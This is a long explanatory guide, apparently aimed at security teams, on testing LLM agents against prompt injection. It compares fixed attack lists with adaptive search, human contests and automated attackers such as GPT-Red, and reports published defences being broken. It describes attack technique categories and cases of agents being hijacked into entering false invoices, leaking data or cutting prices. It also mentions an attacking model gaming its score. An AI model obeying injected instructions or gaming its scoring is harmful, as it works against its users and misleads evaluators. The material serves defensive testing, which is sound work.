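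When researchers used 900 requests to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of comparisons, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so in absolute terms the average error was still under two percentage points. But the researchers assumed that the large set contained the same kinds of request as the small one, and that nobody adapted their requests to the model.

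*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. It measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one example, the true probability was about 60 times the forecast.

A rare kind of prompt can cause this. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum built sets of attacks on a password in which 0.32% of the prompts belonged to an especially effective type. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted only to the milder prompts can't predict the effect of the rare type. Schwarzer and Niekum retrained the model so that its failures followed the line more closely, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors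 of 14 to 60 in their main experiments. Developers who can train their own models could also try this.

Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of rare failures by making them more common and then correcting for the change. They altered a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, collected its harmful answers, and weighted each by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version gives a certain answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repeated sampling, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Like Anthropic's probe, it requires access to the model's internals.

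The email company could collect the data for Feng and colleagues' method, which needs only a record of which attempts succeeded. But its 60 failures aren't enough to fit the curve, because they contain no information about how successes are spread between easy and hard attacks.

### Estimating the techniques nobody has used yet

Once testers have some successes, they can use Good–Turing estimation to gauge how often further successes would involve a technique new to them. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), Good published the method in 1953 after working with Alan Turing on code breaking at Bletchley Park.

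Suppose a longer test of the assistant produces 40 successful attacks, and the testers label each with the technique it used. Ten of the 40 used a technique that appears only once in the list. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore that about 25% (10/40) of further successes by the same testers would use a new technique. The reasoning is that if one of the 40 attacks is picked at random, there is a 25% chance that none of the other 39 used its technique, so it would have counted as new to testers who had seen only those 39.

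With only 40 successes, the 25% estimate is rough. At 95% confidence, the error bound quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) works out at 83 percentage points for 40 samples and 8 points for 4,000, though typical errors are smaller because the bound has to cover the worst case. The estimate also depends on how reviewers label the techniques. If one reviewer files "pretends to be the manager" and "pretends to be an auditor" separately and another files both under "claims authority", the second will find fewer techniques that appear only once.

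Software testers use the same estimate to decide when to stop. *Fuzzing* tools send a program millions of varied inputs to try to make it crash. In an example from *STADS* (2018), a tool sent 63.6 million inputs to an image-reading program in 12 hours without causing a crash. The tool had reached 447 paths through the program exactly once each, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 447 in 63.6 million, or seven in a million. After another 12 hours, that chance was below one in a million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that when a test has exposed no errors, this figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one, because the first error would itself be a new kind of behaviour.

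*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing estimation to deployed machine learning systems, counting situations with too little data as well as those that never appeared. Red teamers could likewise treat any technique they have tried only a few times, for example fewer than ten, as unexplored.

None of these estimates carries over to a different attacker. *STADS* limits its statistical claims to the inputs its tool can generate, and even for that tool a forecast can be wrong, because the tool learns as it runs. In the example, an extrapolation made after 10 minutes predicted that the tool would exercise 71.7% of the program's code by 15 minutes. The tool reached 83.3% because it had been adapting its inputs to what it found.

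People differ from one another far more than two runs of the same tool do. If staff achieved all 40 successes with two role-play techniques, using each 20 times, no technique would appear only once and the estimate would be 0%. This would mean that those staff had run out of ideas, as an automated tool does when it keeps repeating one technique. A fraudster who knows how suppliers change their bank details might never use role-play, so nearly all of their successes could be new to the company.

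## Fixed attack lists compared with attackers who adapt

When a company's staff run out of ideas for attacks, they can use collections that researchers have published of attacks that worked before. A short program can try thousands of them on the email assistant overnight. This static attack set contains more techniques than six colleagues are likely to think of. It also tests every product against the same attacks, but the developers of defences have usually seen those attacks already.

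### Why a fixed list ages

Developers use published attacks to build defences, either by training models and detectors on them or by rewording a system prompt until the attacks stop working. A defence built this way will do well against those attacks even if it stops no others. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argues that fitting a defence to known attacks does more damage in security than similar overfitting does elsewhere in machine learning. A speech recogniser that works only on common phrases still helps people who use those phrases, but an attacker has good reason to avoid well-known attacks.

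Attack lists also become outdated because models improve. In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest and kept 2,679 successful attacks from it (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than a year later, OpenAI replayed human attacks from the contest against a new model, GPT-5.6, and none worked. But an automated attacker that wrote new attacks for the same scenarios still succeeded just under 4% of the time, a weakness that a test using only the stored attacks would have missed.

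The usefulness of a fixed attack list also depends on which models its attacks originally beat. Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection on all the models in the contest. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Gray Swan keeps most of the collection private, and the 95 attacks it published worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. That is a responsible choice, but a company whose assistant runs on one of those closed models would learn almost nothing from trying them.

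*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from NIST's AI centre, CAISI, concludes that security evaluations have to keep changing because real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to each target.

### The same mistake in image recognition

Researchers in image recognition went through this cycle years earlier with adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier mislabels them. Leading conferences published many defences, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, familiar attacks. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images. Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered images also failed. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, the only training that gave meaningful protection kept generating new alterations aimed at the classifier's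 current weaknesses. Even this training protected only against the kinds of alteration it used.

For images, a simple program using little computation could find a successful alteration far more effectively than any person, so testing a defence properly meant writing such a program. This approach works less well on text, because a program can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel's brightness, and replacing one word can change a model's reply unpredictably. GCG, a well-known method, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. Many people who proposed defences for language models nonetheless tested them with programs of this kind using little computation, or with a list of old attacks, and treated the failure of those attacks as evidence of security.

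### How an adaptive attack works

*The Attacker Moves Second* describes adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by how close it came to the goal, selects the most promising, and uses the results to update the next proposals. For example, a tester might send the email assistant four fake supplier emails and find that it ignores three but asks the employee about the fourth. The tester would then write several variations on the fourth.

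The loop has four common forms:

- **Gradient attacks** use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of token would make the forbidden output more likely. They are still unreliable on text.
- **Reinforcement learning** rewards an attacking model for attacks that work and adjusts its weights so that it produces more of them. In the study, the attacking model had five tries in each session, with feedback after every try, and ran 32 sessions per target. The researchers also gave it the section of each defence's paper that explains the method.
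- **Search** leaves the attacking model unchanged and improves a pool of texts. In the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier candidates, and the program kept the best ones of various lengths and styles so that the pool stayed diverse.
- **Human attackers** write an attack, watch what happens, and revise it.

Scoring the attempts matters as much as proposing them. If an attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded, it can't tell which failures came closer, and until one succeeds the search is little better than guessing. The researchers therefore had another model rate each attempt in the search from 1 to 10. But a poorly chosen score can mislead. Against one defence, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand to exclude tricks like this.

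Feedback can improve an attack quickly. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested an automated attacker on simulated customer-management tasks. Its success rate was about 37% after one round, over 85% within three, and close to 100% after ten. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), Kang, Rawls and colleagues had the agent under attack diagnose why each attack failed and a separate model write the next one. When they withheld the agent's reasoning from the diagnosis, attack success fell by between 6% and 17%.

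Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, an attacker that revised its attack after each query succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. Independent attempts, on which the 4.9% upper bound depends, are therefore one of the weaker ways to use 60 tries.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the forms of attack they thought most likely to work, and they achieved success rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

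Three of the defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but search attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time. RPO adds an instruction that a program has optimised to prevent jailbreaks. A reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time, and a gradient attack 96%.

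Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks. Reinforcement learning beat two of them, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, in every case. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, and search raised this to 96%.

The study also tested four learned detectors: Protect AI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The search program received each detector's confidence score as feedback. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, the program succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and at least 90% against the other three. Many of the successful texts, like Blue41's routing note, contained nothing obviously harmful.

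The last two defences depend on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and treats failure as a sign of injection. Reinforcement learning bypassed it every time, and the protected model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls. On one model, search still beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about it, compared with 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

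The AgentDojo results show how much a fixed attack can miss. The fixed attack in the table is a single template that comes with the benchmark, while the search could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
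| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that the undefended model was already secure and that all seven defences worked perfectly. Search succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time. Some defences may also help one model more than another, since Spotlighting barely changed the search's success rate against Gemini but reduced it to 47% against GPT-5 Mini. The search program ran only once per scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

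PIGuard was the most effective defence for Gemini, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

The study left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Its results therefore don't show that every possible defence fails.

### Five hundred people and six colleagues

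The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and eventually beat all 40 challenges. Each challenge used a task from AgentDojo and one of ten models, some with a defence and some without. Participants typed an injection into a box, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and then received an automatic verdict. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, so people had a reason to keep experimenting after their first success.

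At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The contest had little in common with the email company's two days of manual testing, so this result is not good evidence for that kind of testing.

| | Email company's staff | Contest participants | Search program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | 6 | More than 500 | One run per scenario |
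| Budget | Two days of staff time | $20,000 in prizes, plus the cost of running the contest | Up to 800 queries per scenario |
| Knowledge of the defence | Whatever each person happened to know | None given | Full details in some tests |
| Feedback | Mostly replies in a chat window | The agent's reasoning and tool calls, and a verdict | The target's output and a score |
| Result | No successes in 60 attempts | Success in all 29 scenarios | Success in 69% of scenarios |

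The participants succeeded without being told that some of the models had a defence. The study recommends giving human attackers full details of every defence, so an AI company's test that follows this advice should be harder for a defence to pass than this contest was.

The participants did well in large part because there were many of them. Many people worked on each scenario independently, while the program had one run at each, which made the comparison somewhat unfair to the program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the program beat the other two.

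Most submissions failed, even in this contest. Only 0.3% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash when MELON protected it. If the email assistant were equally hard to attack and the staff were as skilled at attacking it as the average participant, 60 independent attempts would have about an 84% chance of all failing.

Average success rates can also be misleading when people choose what to attack. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Flash in 28.8% of submissions without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. The defence probably did not make the model that much weaker. More skilled people may have attacked the defended version, or people may have reused what they had learned from attacking the undefended version.

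The staff's 60 attempts might have been enough for a good adaptive attack on one goal. In 19 of the 28 combinations of model and defence that the search program attacked, at least half of its successes took fewer than 60 queries. The program directed those queries at a single goal and used the result of each round to plan the next, whereas the staff spread their attempts across whatever came to mind.

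### Whether such attackers are realistic

Real fraudsters may not have the advantages that attackers had in these tests. A stranger who emails a false invoice to the assistant, for example, might not learn that it worked until the money arrives. The search program had access to the detectors' confidence scores. Participants in Gray Swan's contest could read the agent's reasoning and the whole conversation before their injection, and they knew the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues accept that this gave participants more help than they would have in real life, and describe their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

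*The Attacker Moves Second* tests whether each defence works and doesn't measure how hard it is to break. Security researchers have long assumed that attackers know how a system works, and the study also assumes that they have ample computing power. The researchers accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if that amount is beyond current technology. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day doesn't meet this standard.

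This is a good reply to a developer who claims that a defence is robust. It is less useful to a company deciding whether a defence is worth installing, because many of its attackers will be careless or in a hurry. The researchers accept this for detectors, which they consider easy to deploy and useful for stopping unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

The company still shouldn't assume that only experts can carry out strong attacks. In Gray Swan's contest, one participant wrote 63 almost identical attacks from a template that presented the situation as a simulation. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Once somebody publishes or sells such a template, people with much less skill can use it.

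An attacker who gets no feedback from the real target can also practise on a copy. Anyone can download several of the detectors in the study, and a fraudster can rent the same language model as the company. Wallace and colleagues tested this approach on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices and ordering stock. They gave their automated attacker, GPT-Red, a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then achieved all three of its goals against the real machine: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

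### People and automated attackers in late 2026

The 69% success rate for automated search is out of date. It came from a program that used a 2025 model to write its attacks, and both the automated attackers and the models under attack have improved since then.

In its spring 2025 contest, Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models, of which 62,000 succeeded, and paid $171,800 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored the contest with leading AI companies, and participants could use both direct chat and indirect injection (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025).

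The late 2025 contest was smaller, with 464 people making about 272,000 attempts for a share of $40,000. It was also stricter in one respect, because an attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of this. Participants still succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so participants didn't seem to be running out of attacks when the contest ended.

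Strong models now take much longer to break. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time the UK AI Security Institute needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, although its testers eventually broke every system. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, described a similar change in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). In the company's first contest, in September 2024, people could usually jailbreak even the strongest models within about a day. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are both able and willing to do it.

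Automated attackers have become much stronger over the same period. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by having it attack a varied group of models that were learning to resist it. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid attack that worked, and the defending models earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent main models.

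Wallace and colleagues then compared GPT-Red with human attackers. They took scenarios from Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, removed the human attacks, and had AI models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, did about as well as the humans when writing a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could practise on the target. GPT-Red did best, beating the humans by a wide margin.

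This is strong evidence that the best automated attackers now outperform the typical contest participant on similar tasks. But OpenAI tested its own attacker on its own model, and each scenario specified where the injection would go and what it had to achieve. Wallace and colleagues warn that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack it hasn't considered. They also gave GPT-Red less training on images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks.

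In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Automated attackers also work faster than people. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a benchmark of 70 attack challenges on which leading models solved up to 61% and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on the difficult ones. However, Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that thousands of the attacks a program finds may be one attack repeated.

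People are still better at working from a vague brief. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) finds that human red teamers can use their judgement to plan an attack from a description of the context, whereas AI agents need detailed instructions on methods. But agents can work with any interface, while people are usually given simple ones.

AI companies continue to pay for both automated and human attacks. Anthropic has evaluated its models with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and joined Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI in sponsoring a $300,000 contest for human attackers in autumn 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six earlier rounds of Gray Swan's indirect injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. The sponsors would have little reason to keep funding these contests if their automated attackers already found everything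 that people do.

The email company can't use GPT-Red, which OpenAI built for its own testing, but it could run a search program with a leading model as the attacker. Once someone specifies the entry point and the goal, the program would probably find more weaknesses in a night than the six colleagues found in two days. It would be much less likely to test whether a new supplier could put an instruction in the address field of a registration form, unless someone had told it about the form.

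## How to design a systematic adversarial test

Before writing any attacks, a team has to work out who might attack the application, where an attacker could put text, and what harm could follow.

In the invented example, the email company has now added a learned detector to its 200-phrase keyword filter and has a month to test the assistant properly.

### The attacker, the entry points and the goals

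In the company's half-page threat model, the attacker is a fraudster who can send emails, attach files and register as a supplier, but can't log in or change the language model or its system prompt. The fraudster knows how the phrase list and the detector work, can rent the same model to practise on, and can send a few hundred emails. The company decides not to test for misuse by its own staff, and records that decision in the threat model.

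*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft NIST taxonomy (Hamin, 2026), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, so it is a useful checklist for this step. The draft concentrates on agents, and NIST is accepting comments on it until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

Next, the developers and an accounts clerk trace every route by which an outsider's text reaches the model. They find four: the body of an email, an attachment, a supplier's record (including the address field), and text that an employee pastes into the chat from elsewhere. They also agree that a fraudster might want to get a false invoice into the accounts system, extract private data from the mailbox, or stop the assistant from entering a genuine invoice. Pairing each of the four routes with each of the three goals gives 12 scenarios.

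A ready-made list of attack goals can leave out the worst ones. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* added three that the AgentDojo benchmark didn't cover: running a program from an untrusted address, stealing data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The tested agent frequently obeyed the malicious instructions for all three.

### Success as an observable event

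UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends turning each policy into a requirement that a safeguard must meet. The email company's policy is to pay only approved suppliers, so the safeguard must stop any outsider from making the assistant enter an invoice with an unapproved account number. A program can check for such invoices in a test copy of the accounts system.

| Attacker's goal | Event that counts as a success |
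| --- | --- |
| Enter a false invoice | The accounts system contains an invoice with the test fraudster's account number |
| Extract private data | A draft reply to an outside address reveals a secret that the testers planted in the mailbox |
| Suppress a genuine invoice | An invoice that reached the mailbox is still missing from the accounts system an hour later |

If the assistant could send emails itself, the second event would be a message arriving at an outside address. In all three cases, the assistant's reply doesn't show whether the event happened. The assistant may promise to enter an invoice and never do it, or refuse after it has already entered it.

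The company also decides before the test what result it would accept. It will not launch if any false invoice gets through. It will tolerate a leak into a draft in one scenario, because an employee reads each draft before sending it. If the company set these limits after the test, it would be tempted to choose ones the assistant had already met.

An average across tasks can hide a high success rate on a dangerous one. CAISI tried five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them, and the average success rate was 57%. The rate was low for the theft but high for running a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. The email company therefore reports the success rate for each task separately.

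### Three sources of attacks

The company starts by choosing 20 known attacks for each scenario. It rewrites them to involve invoices and suppliers, half in English and half in Portuguese because it has Brazilian suppliers. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) similarly points out that a success rate for a banking chatbot can be misleading if the test prompts have nothing to do with banking.

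For the next set of attacks, the company gives a leading model a description of each scenario and up to 200 attempts, with feedback after each one. CAISI's results show why new attacks are worth developing. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the new attacks on some of the user's tasks and measured them on others, so the 81% wasn't the result of fitting an attack to the test. The email company likewise develops attacks on half of its sample mailboxes and measures them on the other half.

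Human attackers test the system last. As CAISI argues, public competitions give a better idea than fixed tests of what determined attackers can do, but they cost too much for this company. Instead, it hires a security tester, who is joined by the accounts clerk and a developer from another project. Each has two days, full details of the defence, and access to the test system's logs.

Testers who choose their own attacks would probably return to whatever worked first. Weidinger and colleagues addressed this in STAR by using software to write a different instruction for each conversation. Each instruction specified which rule to make the model break, how hard to push, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information. It also required the attacker to pick a topic before starting and, for hate speech and stereotypes, named a demographic group to target. In January 2024, 225 people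 produced 8,360 conversations this way, averaging about 16 turns. They were paid for their time, not per success, so they had no reason to rush.

STAR's results show that instructions direct people's effort but don't necessarily spread it evenly. When the researchers sorted samples from several projects into 20 subject groups, 42% of STAR's conversations fell into two groups about gender and race, compared with 37% in the two largest groups for Anthropic's earlier open-ended exercise. STAR concentrated on gender and race because its organisers had asked for those subjects. Only one of its 3,976 sampled conversations fell into the two groups about mathematics and software. Similarly, if the email company's plan left out an entry point, its instructions would leave it out too.

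The company's version is a stack of cards. On one card, the instructions are to use the supplier record, aim for a false invoice, write in Portuguese and avoid pretending to be a manager. The tester spends an hour on each card and has the last afternoon free for ideas that aren't on the cards.

### Counting techniques

The number of successful attacks is a poor guide to how much a test has covered. He et al. demonstrated this in November 2026 by running two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

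The researchers then used each collection to train a separate copy of the model to resist attacks. They tested both copies on 40 new tasks, using one fixed and two adaptive attacks that neither copy had been trained on, and recorded the highest of the three attack success rates. That rate was 47.5% for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's collection also produced the more vulnerable copy in three of the four combinations of model and training method.

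The likely reason is that both tools reused a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Their measures to encourage variety compared only the wording of attacks, and RL-Hammer's developers had found that the tool could satisfy these measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE, a system built by He and colleagues, measures variety by technique instead. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out task details such as names and account numbers. Software condenses thousands of these descriptions into 32 basic techniques. When a new attack succeeds, another model rates how fully the known techniques explain it, and the software converts the rating to a score, e, between 0 and 1. The attacker then earns a bonus of 1 − e on top of its reward for succeeding. A reworded version of a known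 technique might have an e of 0.95 and earn 0.05, while a new technique with an e of 0.2 would earn 0.8. Failed attacks earn no bonus, so the attacker isn't rewarded for attacks that are original but don't work. Every 25 training steps, the software adds newly discovered techniques to its list and keeps the old ones, so the bonus for repeating a new technique soon shrinks.

He and colleagues also checked whether the older tools had stopped learning, using the score to measure how well the techniques in each tool's collection explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE's eventually reached about 0.60. PIPETTE also broke 70.54% of the practice tasks, slightly more than PISmith. Training on PIPETTE's attacks by the same method reduced the worst success rate from 47.5% to 20%.

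The complete system, which also uses a new training method, reduced the success rate of an adaptive search from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B. The search could make up to 248 attempts per task. SecOPD, another defence that retrains the model, reduced the success rate only to 30% on Qwen3.6-27B.

All of these tests used the same 40 tasks, so the gap between 47.5% and 27.5% is 19 tasks against 11. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%, overlap. He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten an undefended Qwen3-4B on them, so the results are a stress test and not an estimate for ordinary tasks. The adaptive searches used a small attacking model and had no instructions aimed at PIPETTE, so a stronger attacker might do better. Nobody compared the technique scores with human judgements, and the collections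 differed in size as well as variety, so repetition is a plausible but unproven explanation for the gap.

The email company can count techniques without these tools. It groups rewordings of the same attack together, labels each distinct attack by the weakness it exploits, and records it in a coverage table. The table below shows how many distinct attacks the company tried with the defence on and, in brackets, how many worked.

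| Technique | Email text | Attachment | Supplier record | Pasted into chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims authority | 31 (2) | 24 (1) | 12 (0) | 15 (0) |
| Pretends the task is finished | 22 (0) | 18 (0) | 9 (1) | 11 (0) |
| Poses as workflow data, such as tags or to-do items | 27 (4) | 19 (2) | 14 (3) | 6 (0) |
| Disguises the text | 25 (0) | 21 (1) | 3 (0) | 10 (0) |
| Spreads the attack over several messages | 8 (1) | 2 (0) | 0 | 0 |

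Seven of the 20 cells contain fewer than ten attacks, so the company knows where to test next. Nobody tried to spread an attack over several pasted messages, and without the table the company might mistake the lack of successes there for good news. Three of the 15 successes each used a technique that worked only once, so by Good–Turing estimation about 20% of further successes by these testers would use a technique that had not worked before. The table covers only the techniques that somebody thought to list, so the company adds a row whenever a tester invents another.

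### Attempts, repeats and stopping

The company fixes its budget before the test starts. It runs each known attack five times, which makes 100 runs per scenario. The automated search stops at its first success in a scenario or after 200 attempts. When an attack works, the software repeats it 20 times to find out how reliable it is. The human testers finish after two days, but get another day if they found a new technique that worked on their last day.

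Without a rule for when to stop testing, a team could stop as soon as the results looked good. The number of attempts also changes the result. When CAISI repeated its five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A fraudster can resend an email at almost no cost, so the higher figure is more relevant for an email assistant.

If all 200 search attempts fail in a scenario, the company reports only that result. It doesn't apply the rule of three, because the attempts weren't independent.

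### With the defence off, and with no attack at all

A low success rate can mean that the defence is strong, that the model would have resisted anyway, or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, the company reruns the known attacks and the search with the phrase list and detector switched off. The search starts from scratch each time, because an attacker would adapt to whichever version they faced.

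| Test | Defence off | Defence on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs of known attacks that succeeded | 96 of 1,200 | 6 of 1,200 |
| Scenarios in which the search succeeded | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Scenarios in which the human testers succeeded | Not tested | 3 of 12 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 94 of 100 | 88 of 100 |

If the company had tested only with known attacks, it could have advertised a defence that stops 94% of them. The search still broke five scenarios with the defence on, and the human testers broke a sixth by putting an instruction in the address field of a supplier's record.

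The harmless tasks measure how much legitimate work the defence prevents. The company takes 100 ordinary requests from last year, including difficult ones such as a supplier's request that staff ignore a previous invoice. Of these 100 tasks, the defence prevents the assistant from completing six that it would otherwise have finished.

A defence that does well on clean emails can also do badly on emails that contain an attack, because a detector may discard a whole email to remove one sentence. To measure this, He and colleagues counted how many user tasks the model completed with each defence, both with and without an attack. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over five fixed attacks on AgentDojo.

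| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
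| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

With Prompt Guard, the agent finished only about a quarter of its tasks under attack, though the defence seems harmless in the last column. CaMeL has one model write the plan from the user's request alone before another model reads any outside text. It stopped nearly all the attacks but also blocked some legitimate actions that depended on what the agent read. PIPETTE trains the agent to ignore the planted instruction and keep using the rest of the text, which probably explains why it did best in all three columns. Its lead over no defence in the last column is only three tasks out of 97, and differences that small mean little.

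A high completion rate isn't enough by itself either, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. Under adaptive attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed 92.5% of user tasks with SecOPD and 90% with PIPETTE, but it obeyed the attacker six times as often with SecOPD. The email company therefore puts a genuine invoice in some of its attack emails and checks separately whether the assistant entered that invoice and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

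### Checking the grader

A program can reliably check the accounts system for an invoice. Leaks are harder to score because the assistant might translate or paraphrase the planted secret, and a search for the exact words would then miss it. Many teams use a language model to identify which replies show a successful attack.

In a small test, one grading error can noticeably change the result. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, a 2026 demonstration by a security company, tested a deliberately weak chatbot that could look up the weather, fetch documents and send emails. Ordinary users were supposed to have access only to the weather, but nothing except the model enforced this. The grader reported that the chatbot had passed 93.33% of the cases. NVISO's tester then read the replies and found one successful attack that the grader had missed, which lowered the pass rate to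 86.66%. These percentages fit a test of 15 cases in which the correction raised the count of successful attacks from one to two.

In another case, the grader recorded a success because the chatbot said its reply contained a confidential file. A log of tool calls would have been stronger evidence, because it would have shown whether the chatbot had fetched the file.

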